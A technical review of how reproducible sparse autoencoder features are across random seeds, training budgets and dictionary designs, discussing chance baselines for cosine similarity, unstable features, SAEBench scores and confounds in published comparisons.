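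Li also trained SAEs of both widths on 12,288 distinct activations, repeated about 2,700 times. The overlap between seeds was at most 0.0034. In the narrow SAEs, the average feature fired about 400,000 times, slightly more than in the wide SAEs that had reached an overlap of 0.198. Many updates on few examples evidently don't make two runs agree. Ghosh and colleagues compared runs on reduced data with a 500-million-token baseline, and also conclude that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

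Paulo and Belrose suspect that a common seed inflated the match rate when another team matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers. Li's runs give a rough idea of how large this effect can be, since sharing starting weights made the overlap between a pair of SAEs about one and a half times as large. The inflation in Gemma Scope could be smaller, because its SAEs trained on at least 20 times as many tokens and the effect shrinks with training. It could also differ because Li compared SAEs on the same layer. A proper seed baseline for a match between two Gemma Scope dictionaries would require retraining at least one of them from another seed.

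### How similar two random dictionaries are

Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7, so the share of features whose best match exceeds a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9 is close to zero for random dictionaries. Their mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is still well above zero, because it averages each feature's best match among thousands of directions.

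The size of this random level follows from three steps. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is roughly normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The chance that it exceeds some value t is therefore roughly e^(−dt²/2). Among n random vectors, the expected number above t is n times as large, and the largest cosine lies near the value of t where this number equals one:

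n · e^(−dt²/2) = 1, so t ≈ √(2 ln n / d)

For d = 1,024 and n = 4,096, ln n is 8.32, and t is √(16.64 / 1,024) = 0.127.

This is somewhat too high, because the exponential in the second step overstates the chance of a large cosine by about a factor of ten. The standard correction for the largest of n normal values is

t ≈ (b − (ln ln n + 1.38) / 2b) / √d, with b = √(2 ln n)

which gives 0.114. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, derived the random level from the same kind of argument, and the predictions came within 0.03% of measured values for dimensions between 128 and 1,024.

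| Activation length d | Features n | Rough formula | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 0.180 | 0.161 |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.076 | 0.070 |

The MMCS expected by chance depends far more on the length of the activations than on the width of the dictionary. For example, if pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features have an MMCS of 0.2 on each of two language models, that score is barely above chance for a model with 512-dimensional activations, but 3.5 times the chance level for a model with 4,096-dimensional activations.

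Dividing by the random level, as Liu does, fixes this problem but creates another. MMCS can't exceed 1, so the largest possible multiple is one divided by the random level. With 4,096 features, this is about 6 for activations of length 512 and about 17 for activations of length 4,096. A multiple of 5 would be nearly perfect agreement in the first case and poor agreement in the second. One alternative is to measure how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the SAEs have covered:

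(MMCS − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the random level. This is 0 for random dictionaries and 1 for identical ones, whatever the subject model.

### A width threshold that disappeared

Liu gives the clearest example of a difference in agreement that disappeared with more training. Liu compared SAEs of different widths, all on layer 21 of one model, Pythia-410M. Agreement between seeds seemed to depend on the ratio of dictionary width to the effective rank of the activations.

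Effective rank is an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. In the usual definition, pᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in the total, where the singular values measure how far the vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of them has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.2. A threshold in the ratio of dictionary width to effective rank would be appealing because it would mean that the geometry of a model's activations determines how large a dictionary can be before its features become arbitrary.

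With enough training, however, SAEs at every ratio from 1.3 to 10 reached an MMCS of 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level, and the threshold disappeared. A simple explanation is that wider dictionaries needed more training. The widest had almost eight times as many features as the narrowest, so with equal tokens and equal numbers of active features per token, each of its features fired about an eighth as often on average. If the SAEs were compared too early, a difference in training progress would then look like a difference in stability.

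This case involves only one language model, but the same mistake could easily occur when comparing two. Suppose the activations of two models have effective ranks of 400 and 800, and a pair of SAEs with 4,096 features is trained on each model. The ratios of features to effective rank are about 10 and 5. Someone who believed in the threshold might use it to explain why one model's features looked less reproducible, when that model's SAEs just needed more training.

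With more training, agreement between seeds no longer depended sharply on dictionary width, but it was still incomplete. If a dictionary on Pythia-410M had 4,096 features, 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level would be an MMCS of about 0.49 to 0.54, less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same multiple also corresponds to different cosines at different widths, because the random level is about a sixth higher for the widest dictionary than for the narrowest.

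Undertraining could also explain part of the width trend that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M, because they used a budget of 8 billion tokens for every width. The trend could also be real, since their widest dictionaries were much wider than ten times the effective rank. Repeating their width comparison at several budgets would settle how much of the trend comes from undertraining.

### Flat loss and changing features

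Liu tracked SAEs throughout their training on a much smaller model, a transformer with 128-dimensional activations that was trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction loss was flat by epoch 20, but their decoder directions still agreed across seeds no better than random ones. The MMCS of the TopK SAEs then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level.

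This is a smaller multiple of the random level than the 4.3 to 4.7 on Pythia-410M. But the random level in this small model is about 0.30, so a score of 0.73 covers 61% of the distance from random to perfect agreement, more than the Pythia SAEs would cover at a width of 4,096.

Stopping when the loss levelled off would have used about a fiftieth of the training needed for runs with different seeds to agree. A flat loss shows only that further training hardly improves reconstruction. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well, and the small remaining differences in loss may be all that pushes the runs toward a common solution.

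Agreement rose over 1,000 passes here, while Li's 2,700 passes over a small sample produced almost none. Agreement probably depends on how much of the relevant data the SAE has been trained on, and repeating a sample can't add the data it lacks. If the task is ordinary addition of two numbers, it has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, about as many as Li's 12,288 activations. But those are all the inputs the arithmetic model can receive, while Li's sample was a tiny part of what Pythia-70M computes on ordinary text. The two results also use different measures, and an MMCS of 0.73 is possible with few cosines above 0.9.

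Agreement can also rise temporarily when a training recipe resamples dead features, which means giving them new weights during training so that they have another chance to become active. In Liu's arithmetic model, resampling raised the MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, above the 0.73 that SAEs eventually reached without it. The MMCS then fell below that of the SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure. Recipes often point a resampled feature at an input that the SAE reconstructs poorly, so the spike may occur because two runs reconstruct the same inputs poorly and their resampled features briefly point in similar directions.

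Such a spike can mislead a comparison between models. If one model's SAE has many dead features and the other's has few, resampling could raise agreement for the first model only, and a single measurement taken during the spike would make that model's features look unusually stable. Checking that agreement rises between two training budgets doesn't rule this out, because the second measurement could fall on the spike. Measuring at several budgets, including some well after the last resampling step, would reveal the spike.

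### Similar directions and similar behaviour

MMCS compares only decoder directions. Whether two features activate on the same tokens depends on their encoders, which may agree less. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* tested this and found that, with limited compute and activations saved in advance, decoder similarity stayed within 1.5% of the random level even though reconstruction looked converged. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but measures of the features' activations and function lagged behind.

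Li's SAEs on Pythia-70M show how large the remaining difference can be. When a feature was active and had a partner in another seed's SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.9, the partner was active on the same token 84% of the time. Shuffling the tokens reduced this to 8%, so the match was not due to chance. The partner was still inactive 16% of the time, even though the decoder directions were nearly identical. This can happen in a TopK SAE because a small difference in scores is enough to leave one of two similar features out.

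Li also tried to rebuild feature directions of one SAE as positively weighted sums of up to 32 directions from another. Each sum had to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the original direction. This failed for 29% of the decoder directions at layer 3 and 76% of the encoder directions at layer 4. Some of this difference may come from comparing different layers, but a researcher who looked only at decoders would probably still have overestimated how much the two SAEs had in common.

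*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore recommends reporting together the copying error, decoder agreement relative to chance, agreement of activations on new text, and a test against known features or on a downstream task. It also treats the scores for pairs of seeds as dependent. Nine runs form 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects almost a quarter of the scores. Error bars that assume 36 independent measurements are too narrow. To account for this, Li computed intervals for a related score by repeatedly leaving out one run and all its pairs.

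### Features that remain unstable after 10 billion tokens

Agreement might eventually become complete if training went on for long enough. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues found that it did not, at least within 10 billion tokens. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. The usual budget was one billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

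p̂ = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95

A feature counts as stable if its p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if its p̂ is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

They also varied the budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell, then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing but more and more slowly. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens removed only about a fifth of the unstable features. A shortage of examples can't easily explain the rest, because unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average at the usual budget, and at that rate a feature fires 18 million times in 10 billion tokens.

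Gerasimov and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Suppose that twenty true features all have directions in one plane. An SAE can represent that plane with many different sets of directions and make about the same error with each, so each seed may produce a different set. SAEs trained from different seeds would then reliably recover the same plane but not the same individual features.

They tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the 100 lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In real activations, unstable features are less confined to a few dimensions. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE span about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable features.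 But the main directions of one run's unstable features also describe the unstable features of other runs well, as the explanation predicts.

Li's attempt to rebuild one SAE's features from another's supports the same idea. Only 20% of the decoder directions had a good match in a single direction of the other SAE, but combinations brought the total to 71%, with a median of five directions each. When Li randomly rotated the other SAE's dictionary, practically no direction had a good match, so the result isn't just due to having thousands of directions to choose from. However, those SAEs were trained on only 200 million activations, so some of the combinations might become single matches with more training.

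The unstable features in GPT-2 also mattered less. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, still did much less damage to the copy and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatically written explanations more often describe unstable features in terms of spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while stable features more often correspond to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics. If an apparent difference between two models rests mainly on unstable features, another seed might well remove it.

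The design of the SAE had a larger effect than ten times as much training. With about 60 active features per token, 0.3% of features were unstable in an SAE with an L1 penalty, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE. The L1 SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty, and both teams found less agreement when a TopK SAE could use more features per token. A seed baseline from one design or sparsity level therefore can't be reused for another, even if the subject model and the budget are the same.

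One long training run doesn't seem to be the most efficient way to get stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-copies and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After training on about 2 million more tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. During that training, though, some features became less reproducible again. This suggests that the unstable directions help reconstruct the model's activations, which would also explain why ordinary training keeps producing them.

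The geometric explanation may not cover every unstable feature, as the paper acknowledges, and the 8% depends on the cosine threshold. But the explanation does mean that agreement can plateau for reasons other than undertraining. If two language models differ in how many features lie in crowded subspaces, their seed baselines could differ at any training budget. That would be a real difference between the models, but in how their features are arranged rather than in which concepts they represent.

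### Common features in dictionaries of different sizes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more optimistic account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active on any input. Under this and some further conditions, they prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features will learn the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary will keep these and add rarer ones. Two SAEs may therefore share only some of their features even though both describe the same set.

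The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs of the same size trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, most comparisons found no shared features and none found more than 15%.

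The 70% is compatible with the 42% from Pythia because it describes the common features of a small dictionary, which had up to 32 times as many candidates to match in the larger dictionaries. The theory suggests that agreement should be highest for common features, and the seed experiments roughly support this. In GPT-2, stable features fired more than twice as often as unstable ones. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features had partners in all the other SAEs and the rarest had none, although many features in between did not follow the pattern.

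Peng and colleagues also predict that a broad feature can disappear as the dictionary grows and return as it grows further. A medium-sized dictionary may replace a feature for a whole region with features for single countries, and a larger one may have room for both. They found examples among features for word prefixes, geography and species. So if SAEs on two language models have different effective sizes, one dictionary could lack a broad concept that both models represent, and training that dictionary longer at the same width might not recover the concept.

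The proof assumes that the copying error is within a constant factor of the best possible error for a dictionary of that size. This seems hard to reconcile with Liu's arithmetic model, in which the loss was flat while the decoder directions still looked random. If the loss at epoch 20 was close enough to the best possible, the SAEs should already have shared the most common atoms. Either the loss had levelled off too far from the best possible, or the arithmetic model's activations don't satisfy the proof's assumptions. The first possibility is easy to miss in practice, because a loss curve shows how fast the error is falling but not how low it could go.

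## One dictionary recipe trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens

Ghosh and colleagues trained the same SAE recipes on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens of web text and measured how well the SAEs performed and which features they contained. They used Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, and four SAE designs, which were ReLU with an L1 penalty, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK. The Matryoshka design nests smaller dictionaries inside the full one and trains each to reconstruct the activation by itself. The dictionaries had 65,536 features on Qwen and either 16,384 or 65,536 on the other two models.

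The SAE trained on 500 million tokens was the reference for SAEs trained on fewer tokens with the same settings. Functional convergence means that an SAE's test scores approach the reference's, and feature convergence means that its individual features approach the reference's features. In these experiments, many test scores came close to the reference's while most features still had no close match in it.

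### The eight SAEBench tests

The scores come from SAEBench, the test suite by Karvonen and colleagues. One of its eight tests is loss recovered, the effect of the SAE's copy on the subject model's predictions. The others are about features:

- Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates texts with and without a labelled property, such as a positive review, and measures how well it classifies new texts.
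- Absorption measures how far a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to respond to some words because more specific features cover them instead.
- Automated interpretability asks a language model to describe a feature from examples, then to predict from the description which other texts activate it.
- Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, switches off 20 gender features, and measures how much better it then recognises the profession.
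- Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most related to one category and measures whether only the probe for that category gets worse.
- RAVEL edits features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.
- Unlearning forces biology features to negative values and measures how many questions about dangerous biology the model then gets wrong, provided its answers on other subjects hardly change.

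The table gives the scores on Gemma-2-2B of one SAE design, BatchTopK with 16,384 features and 80 active per token. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Sparse probing | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| 1 − absorption | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
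| Spurious correlation removal | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

### Scores that settle early and scores that wander

Loss recovered is close to its final value by 25 million tokens, but the share of the loss that the SAE fails to recover falls from 2.1% at 5 million tokens to 1.3% at 500 million, a drop of more than a third. Because even poor reconstructions score well on this measure, the difference may matter more than it seems to.

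Ghosh and colleagues also count sparse probing among the scores that small budgets largely preserve. It stays in the same range, but it falls from 0.787 to 0.729 between two neighbouring budgets, so a small trend would be hard to see. Karvonen and colleagues had found that this test barely distinguishes between SAE designs, widths and sparsity levels, so a flat curve on it is weak evidence of convergence. RAVEL on Pythia-160M is a more extreme case, with scores between 0.48 and 0.50 at every budget. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The test probably doesn't work on such a small model. Even dictionaries with frozen random directions can do well on some of these tests.

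On Gemma, scores for spurious correlation removal and unlearning show no clear trend as the token budget changes. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on each smaller budget with SAEs trained on the reference budget with the same settings, which gave 12 pairs for ReLU and 4 for BatchTopK. None of the differences in spurious correlation removal were statistically significant. For unlearning, one of the six differences was significant, and it favoured the reference. However, with only four pairs, the BatchTopK comparisons could detect only large or very consistent effects.

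Absorption clearly worsened with training in the ReLU SAEs, although it looks equally erratic in the table. It was worse at 500 million tokens than at 5 million in all 12 pairs, by 0.098 on average. The difference was 0.053 from 25 million tokens and 0.030 from 50 million. A likely reason is that absorption reduces the number of active features. If "starts with S" stays off whenever a feature for one particular S-word is on, the sparsity penalty is smaller, and longer training can produce more of these cases. Koriagin and colleagues also saw absorption rise in their two wider dictionaries as they trained on more varied data. So when researchers compare two language models, the model with the less trained SAE could appear to have cleaner features.

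In their checkpoint sweep, Karvonen and colleagues found that many metrics reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens. They cautioned that small gains in score may still bring large qualitative improvements.

How early a score settles also depends on how settling is defined. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 features for 640 million tokens, and explained variance came within 0.005 of its best value at 20 million distinct activations. They also looked at squared error, which is the same quantity on another scale, and required its gap from the best value to be within 5% of its observed range. That took 80 million activations.

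### Design differences that small budgets hide

The training budget can also change how designs compare. One of the main findings of Karvonen and colleagues was that Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption than other designs. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for Gemma, with 65,536 features and 80 active per token, this advantage is almost absent at 5 million tokens, where Matryoshka scores 0.925 and ordinary BatchTopK 0.899 (higher scores mean less absorption). At 500 million tokens the scores are 0.980 and 0.750, so the gap grew mostly because BatchTopK's absorption got worse. With 160 active features, the gap grew only from 0.044 to 0.063.

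On Qwen3-8B with a target of 80 active features, JumpReLU beats Matryoshka at spurious correlation removal after 5 million training tokens (0.336 to 0.290) but loses after 500 million (0.206 to 0.372). With a target of 160, Matryoshka leads at both budgets, but its lead grows from 0.033 to 0.165. Each score comes from a single SAE, so the numbers aren't very reliable. However, all four BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen scored lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, so undertraining seems to have hidden a real difference between the designs.

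### Features keep changing after the scores settle

Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's criterion, including its cosine threshold of 0.7, to count the features shared with the reference. The table gives the percentage shared at each budget.

| Subject model | Design | 5M tokens | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
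| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |

These percentages rise steadily in every row, even where the test scores hardly move. A looser measure, which counts a feature whenever the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner, is much higher. For BatchTopK on Gemma it was already 67% at 5 million tokens, when the average decoder cosine between partners was 0.454. Partners with a cosine that low can be quite different. In one example from the ReLU SAEs, a feature for medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions, code and lists.

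On Gemma, the gap between the two designs shrinks from 26 points at 5 million tokens to 24 at 25 million and 18 at 50 million. The paper doesn't state the widths used for this comparison, but they may well have been unequal, because its main figures show a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features and ReLU SAEs with 65,536. Unequal width can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap also shrank on Qwen, from 17 points to 11, and both designs had 65,536 features there. The designs may also have differed in sparsity. The ReLU SAEs on Gemma range from about 80 to 1,900 active features per token, and the paper doesn't say which of them it matched.

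The gap could shrink even if undertraining didn't cause it, because each SAE is compared with a reference of its own design. At 500 million tokens, that reference would be the SAE itself, so both designs would reach 100% and the gap would close even if one learned much more reproducible features than the other.

### The order of the three subject models

Gemma has the most shared features in every column. The order of the other two models depends on the token budget and the measure. With BatchTopK, Pythia leads Qwen 1.7% to 1.1% at 5 million tokens, but Qwen is ahead at 25 million and leads by more than three percentage points at 50 million. With ReLU, Pythia stays ahead of Qwen at every budget, though its lead halves.

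On the looser measure, the ReLU order changes. Pythia leads 73.9% to 69.9% at 5 million tokens but trails 79.9% to 82.5% at 50 million. A researcher asking which model has more reproducible features could therefore get either answer, depending on the training budget.

This is one of the few documented cases in which the training budget changes the order of two language models, but the comparison has other problems. Each setting had only one run, so the 0.6-point lead at the smallest budget could be noise. The dictionaries on Pythia may have been narrower than those on Qwen. Sparsity also differed between the models. At a width of 65,536 and the full budget, BatchTopK SAEs set to 80 active features averaged 81 on Gemma and 87 on Qwen when tested, but 268 on Pythia. This can happen because BatchTopK usually replaces its limit with a fixed threshold after training.

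### One reference run, probably with the same starting weights

All the feature results depend on a single reference SAE per setting, trained on 500 million tokens, and these SAEs were probably still changing when training ended. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2 kept gaining stable features well beyond 500 million tokens. A match with the reference shows only that the smaller run and that particular reference run learned something in common.

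To interpret the 28.9% for BatchTopK on Gemma at 50 million tokens, we still need to know how many features two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would share. If they shared 35%, then 28.9% would be close to the most anyone could expect, but if they shared 90%, it would be far below that. Training a second reference with a new seed would let us measure this overlap.

The smaller runs also seem to have started from the same weights as the reference. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched features from ReLU SAEs on Gemma, and in two of them both features have the same number (2782 and 1507). With 16,384 features and unrelated starting weights, the chance of this would be about 1 in 16,000 for each pair.

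Shared starting weights inflate agreement, as in Karl Li's runs on Pythia-70M. The effect could be stronger here after only 5 million tokens, because training has had less time to erase the starting weights. It might also explain why the looser measure is so high at small budgets. In the SAEBench recipe, each decoder direction begins as a copy of its encoder direction. If both runs keep a trace of the same starting vector, the encoder and decoder matchings can select the same partner even if the features have little in common. The 2782 partners had an average cosine below 0.2.

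Dead features could add to the problem. On Qwen at 5 million tokens, about a third of features in each design pass a cosine threshold of 0.3, but 18.6% of ReLU features also pass 0.7, compared with 1.1% for BatchTopK. Some of the ReLU features that match this closely may be common features that train quickly, while others may have died early in both runs and kept their shared starting directions. Early death is less likely with BatchTopK, which has an extra loss term that trains dead features. The paper doesn't report how many features were dead, and leaving them out of the matching would show whether they affect the result.

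### When less data should give the same features

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about two SAEs, one trained on all the available activations and one on a random fixed fraction of them. Under four assumptions, their features become identical, apart from the order, as the total amount of data grows without limit:

- Same objective: both runs use the same design, loss and preprocessing, and give activations the same weight.
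- Reliable samples: the loss on the sampled activations approaches the loss over all possible activations, for every setting of the SAE's weights.
- Successful training: the trained SAE approaches the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- Identifiable features: all SAEs with the lowest possible loss have the same features, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

The proof is short. Let R be the loss over all possible activations and R̂ the loss on the sample. Let θ̂ be the trained SAE and θ* one with the lowest R. If a is the largest difference between R̂ and R for any weights, and η is how far training ends above the lowest possible R̂, then

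R(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + a ≤ R̂(θ*) + η + a ≤ R(θ*) + η + 2a

By the second assumption, *a* shrinks to zero, and by the third, so does *η*. The trained SAE's loss then approaches the best possible loss, and by the fourth assumption, its features approach the only features that achieve that loss. This holds for both SAEs, so their features also approach each other.

Random sampling easily satisfies the first assumption, and the second is plausible for large samples, though convergence is slow for rare features. The other two are the problem. Two runs on the same data with different seeds have exactly the same sample loss, so they would agree if both reached its lowest value and only one dictionary had that value. Real runs share only some of their features. Training may stop in different local minima, many dictionaries may be about equally good, or both.

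Identifiability is especially doubtful. It probably fails for features that share a plane, which is how Gerasimov and colleagues explain unstable features. It also fails for permanently dead features, which can point anywhere without changing the loss.

Even if all four assumptions held, the theorem wouldn't establish whether 5 million tokens are enough. It keeps the fraction fixed while the total grows without limit, so even 1% of the total grows without limit. A corollary covers the looser measure of agreement, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that with finite data the encoder and decoder can be matched to the same partner even when the cosines are low.

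### What changed between budgets is unclear

The paper says that every budget used the same number of optimisation steps, so that only the data varied. It also says that training used each selected activation once. The two statements can't both be true at the stated batch size of 2,048, because a single pass takes about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and about 244,000 for 500 million.

According to the appendix, the ReLU runs raised the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5,000 steps. A run of 2,400 steps would have ended with about half the intended penalty and far more active features. Among the reference SAEs on Gemma with 16,384 features, for example, the one with a penalty of 0.06 has 84 active features per token, and the one with half that penalty has 271. But the SAE trained on 5 million tokens with a penalty of 0.06 has 83. This suggests that the small runs either took many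 more than 2,400 steps or had a shorter, unreported warm-up.

More steps would mean about 100 passes over the same activations or much smaller batches. The small runs could also have kept 1% of a much longer stream of text and trained on 500 million activations. But then the budgets would be mislabelled, and the steep rise in shared features with budget would be hard to explain. The paper doesn't settle which of these happened.

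The answer affects what we can conclude about undertraining from the sweep. If the small runs took fewer steps, their features may have needed longer training, more varied data or both. If they took the same number of steps, they lacked only more varied data.

Koriagin and colleagues separated the two in their runs. When they scored 24 of their SAEs on SAEBench tests, sparse probing scores were nearly flat and automated interpretability scores changed only modestly once there was enough data for good reconstruction. A lack of variety alone can therefore produce a similar pattern of test scores. The researchers didn't match features between runs, so their study can't explain the feature results.

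### Random and diverse selections of activations

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether it matters which activations an SAE trains on. They compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This gives a more varied set but favours unusual activations. On Gemma at 5 million tokens, the activations chosen by farthest-point sampling were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream, while random sampling left the average unchanged. The theorem's first assumption therefore fails for farthest-point sampling, because the SAE minimises its loss on a different mix of activations from the full stream.

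Random sampling gave better reconstruction and usually better spurious correlation removal. Farthest-point sampling gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across all models, designs and budgets. The paper presents this as a trade-off between two kinds of data quality.

However, the two methods also led to different sparsity. On Gemma at 5 million tokens, BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 80 had 80 active features per token after random sampling but 51 after farthest-point sampling. This is probably because longer activations raise the threshold, so fewer features pass it on ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues found that having fewer active features often helps interpretability but hurts reconstruction, so sparsity alone could produce the same trade-off.

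The paper's tables allow a rough correction for the number of active features. At 50 million tokens, the two BatchTopK SAEs of this width trained on random samples have 80 and 160 active features and interpretability scores of 0.835 and 0.778. Linear interpolation gives a score of 0.809 at 116 active features. The farthest-point SAE with 116 active features scores 0.811, so its advantage nearly disappears. The same happens for the wider BatchTopK dictionary and for JumpReLU at both widths, but Matryoshka SAEs keep an advantage of 0.01 to 0.03.

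Sparsity doesn't explain the worse reconstruction, at least at the smallest budget. The same calculation for BatchTopK at 5 million tokens predicts a loss recovered of 0.981, but the farthest-point SAE reached only 0.964.

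## Dictionary designs compared with each other and with untrained baselines

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually train it and an older design with the same settings and compare the scores. If the older design trains more slowly or loses more of its features during training, the new one can score higher without learning better features. A comparison can also miss a difference between dictionaries, because a trained dictionary and a partly random one score nearly the same on some tests. Those tests can't show whether training has finished.

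### Cosine-scored SAEs on Qwen3-8B

In an ordinary SAE, a feature's strength depends on the inner product of its encoder direction and the activation, so longer activations produce stronger features. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is a poor fit for most modern language models, whose layers divide each activation by its length before using it. Their design scores feature i as

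sᵢ = e^b · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, wᵢ) + cᵢ

where x is the activation minus the decoder's constant vector, wᵢ is the encoder direction, and a, b and cᵢ are learned. If a is 0, length has no effect, and if a is 1, the score is an inner product again. Training starts at a = 0, and on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B it settled at 0.26. In a second version, each feature has its own a.

The paper lists four sets of runs on Qwen3-8B with 500 million tokens. Some used an auxiliary loss, an extra term that trains dead features.

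| Run | Layers | Features | Auxiliary loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 18, 27 | 16k | No | Marked as contaminated by initialisation at layers 18 and 27 |
| B | 18 | 65k | Yes | Standard design only, no dead features |
| C | 9, 18, 27 | 16k | No | At layer 27, cosine explains 6.3 points more variance and keeps 2.39 times as many features alive |
| D | 18 | 65k | Yes | Both designs explain the same variance |

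C and D differ in layer, width and auxiliary loss, so the table can't show which of these removed the advantage. Shorter runs in the same paper help narrow down the cause.

The choice of layer alone could account for much of it. After 50 million tokens without the auxiliary loss, the version with a separate a for each feature explained 7.6 points more variance than the standard design at layer 27, but only 1.6 points more at layer 18. The version with one shared a, which run C used, had slightly more dead features than the standard design at layer 18 (85.3% against 82.8%). Without the auxiliary loss, these two designs might have performed about equally at layer 18.

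The auxiliary loss probably matters too. At layer 9, the lead was 3.5 points without it, while the SAEs trained with it had no dead features and were all within 0.6 points of each other. Those SAEs were also wider, but width is a less likely explanation, because tripling the width of the standard SAE at layer 27 without the auxiliary loss gained only about 1.5 points.

Initialisation mostly affects the cosine design, because b sets the initial strength of its features. The default value suits activations of length 64, while the average length on Qwen3-8B is about 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27. Training can raise a scale that starts too low, but it can't always recover from one that starts too high. With the default, every feature died on layer 8 of Mistral-7B, where the average length is 6.3. Setting b from the measured length fixed this but made the results worse on layer 27 of Qwen.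 Run A probably set b from the measured length, since it otherwise resembles run C and its layer 9, where the two methods nearly agree, isn't marked as contaminated. Its results at the other two layers can't be used to compare the designs.

Running both designs at layer 27 with the auxiliary loss would separate the effect of the layer from that of the loss, but the list of 500-million-token runs doesn't include this comparison.

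### How dead features handicap a baseline

At layer 27 after 50 million tokens, 78.3% of the standard SAE's 16,384 features were dead, compared with 28.1% of the cosine SAE's. That leaves about 3,600 working features in the standard SAE and 11,800 in the cosine SAE. In Koriagin and colleagues' runs on Llama, increasing the dictionary from 16k to 64k features added 2.6 to 5 points of explained variance, depending on the training budget. The models and sparsity levels differ, so this is only a rough guide, but the difference in working features could plausibly explain much of the cosine SAE's 7.6-point lead.

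Counts of interpretable features are even more sensitive to this. In a comparison at 100 million tokens without the auxiliary loss, a language model judged 82.1% of the standard SAE's live features interpretable, and 80.1% of those of a related design that also ignores length. But the standard SAE had only 3,529 live features and the related design had 16,332, so the related design had about 4.5 times as many interpretable features. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the related design's features were clearer, although a slightly smaller share of them were interpretable.

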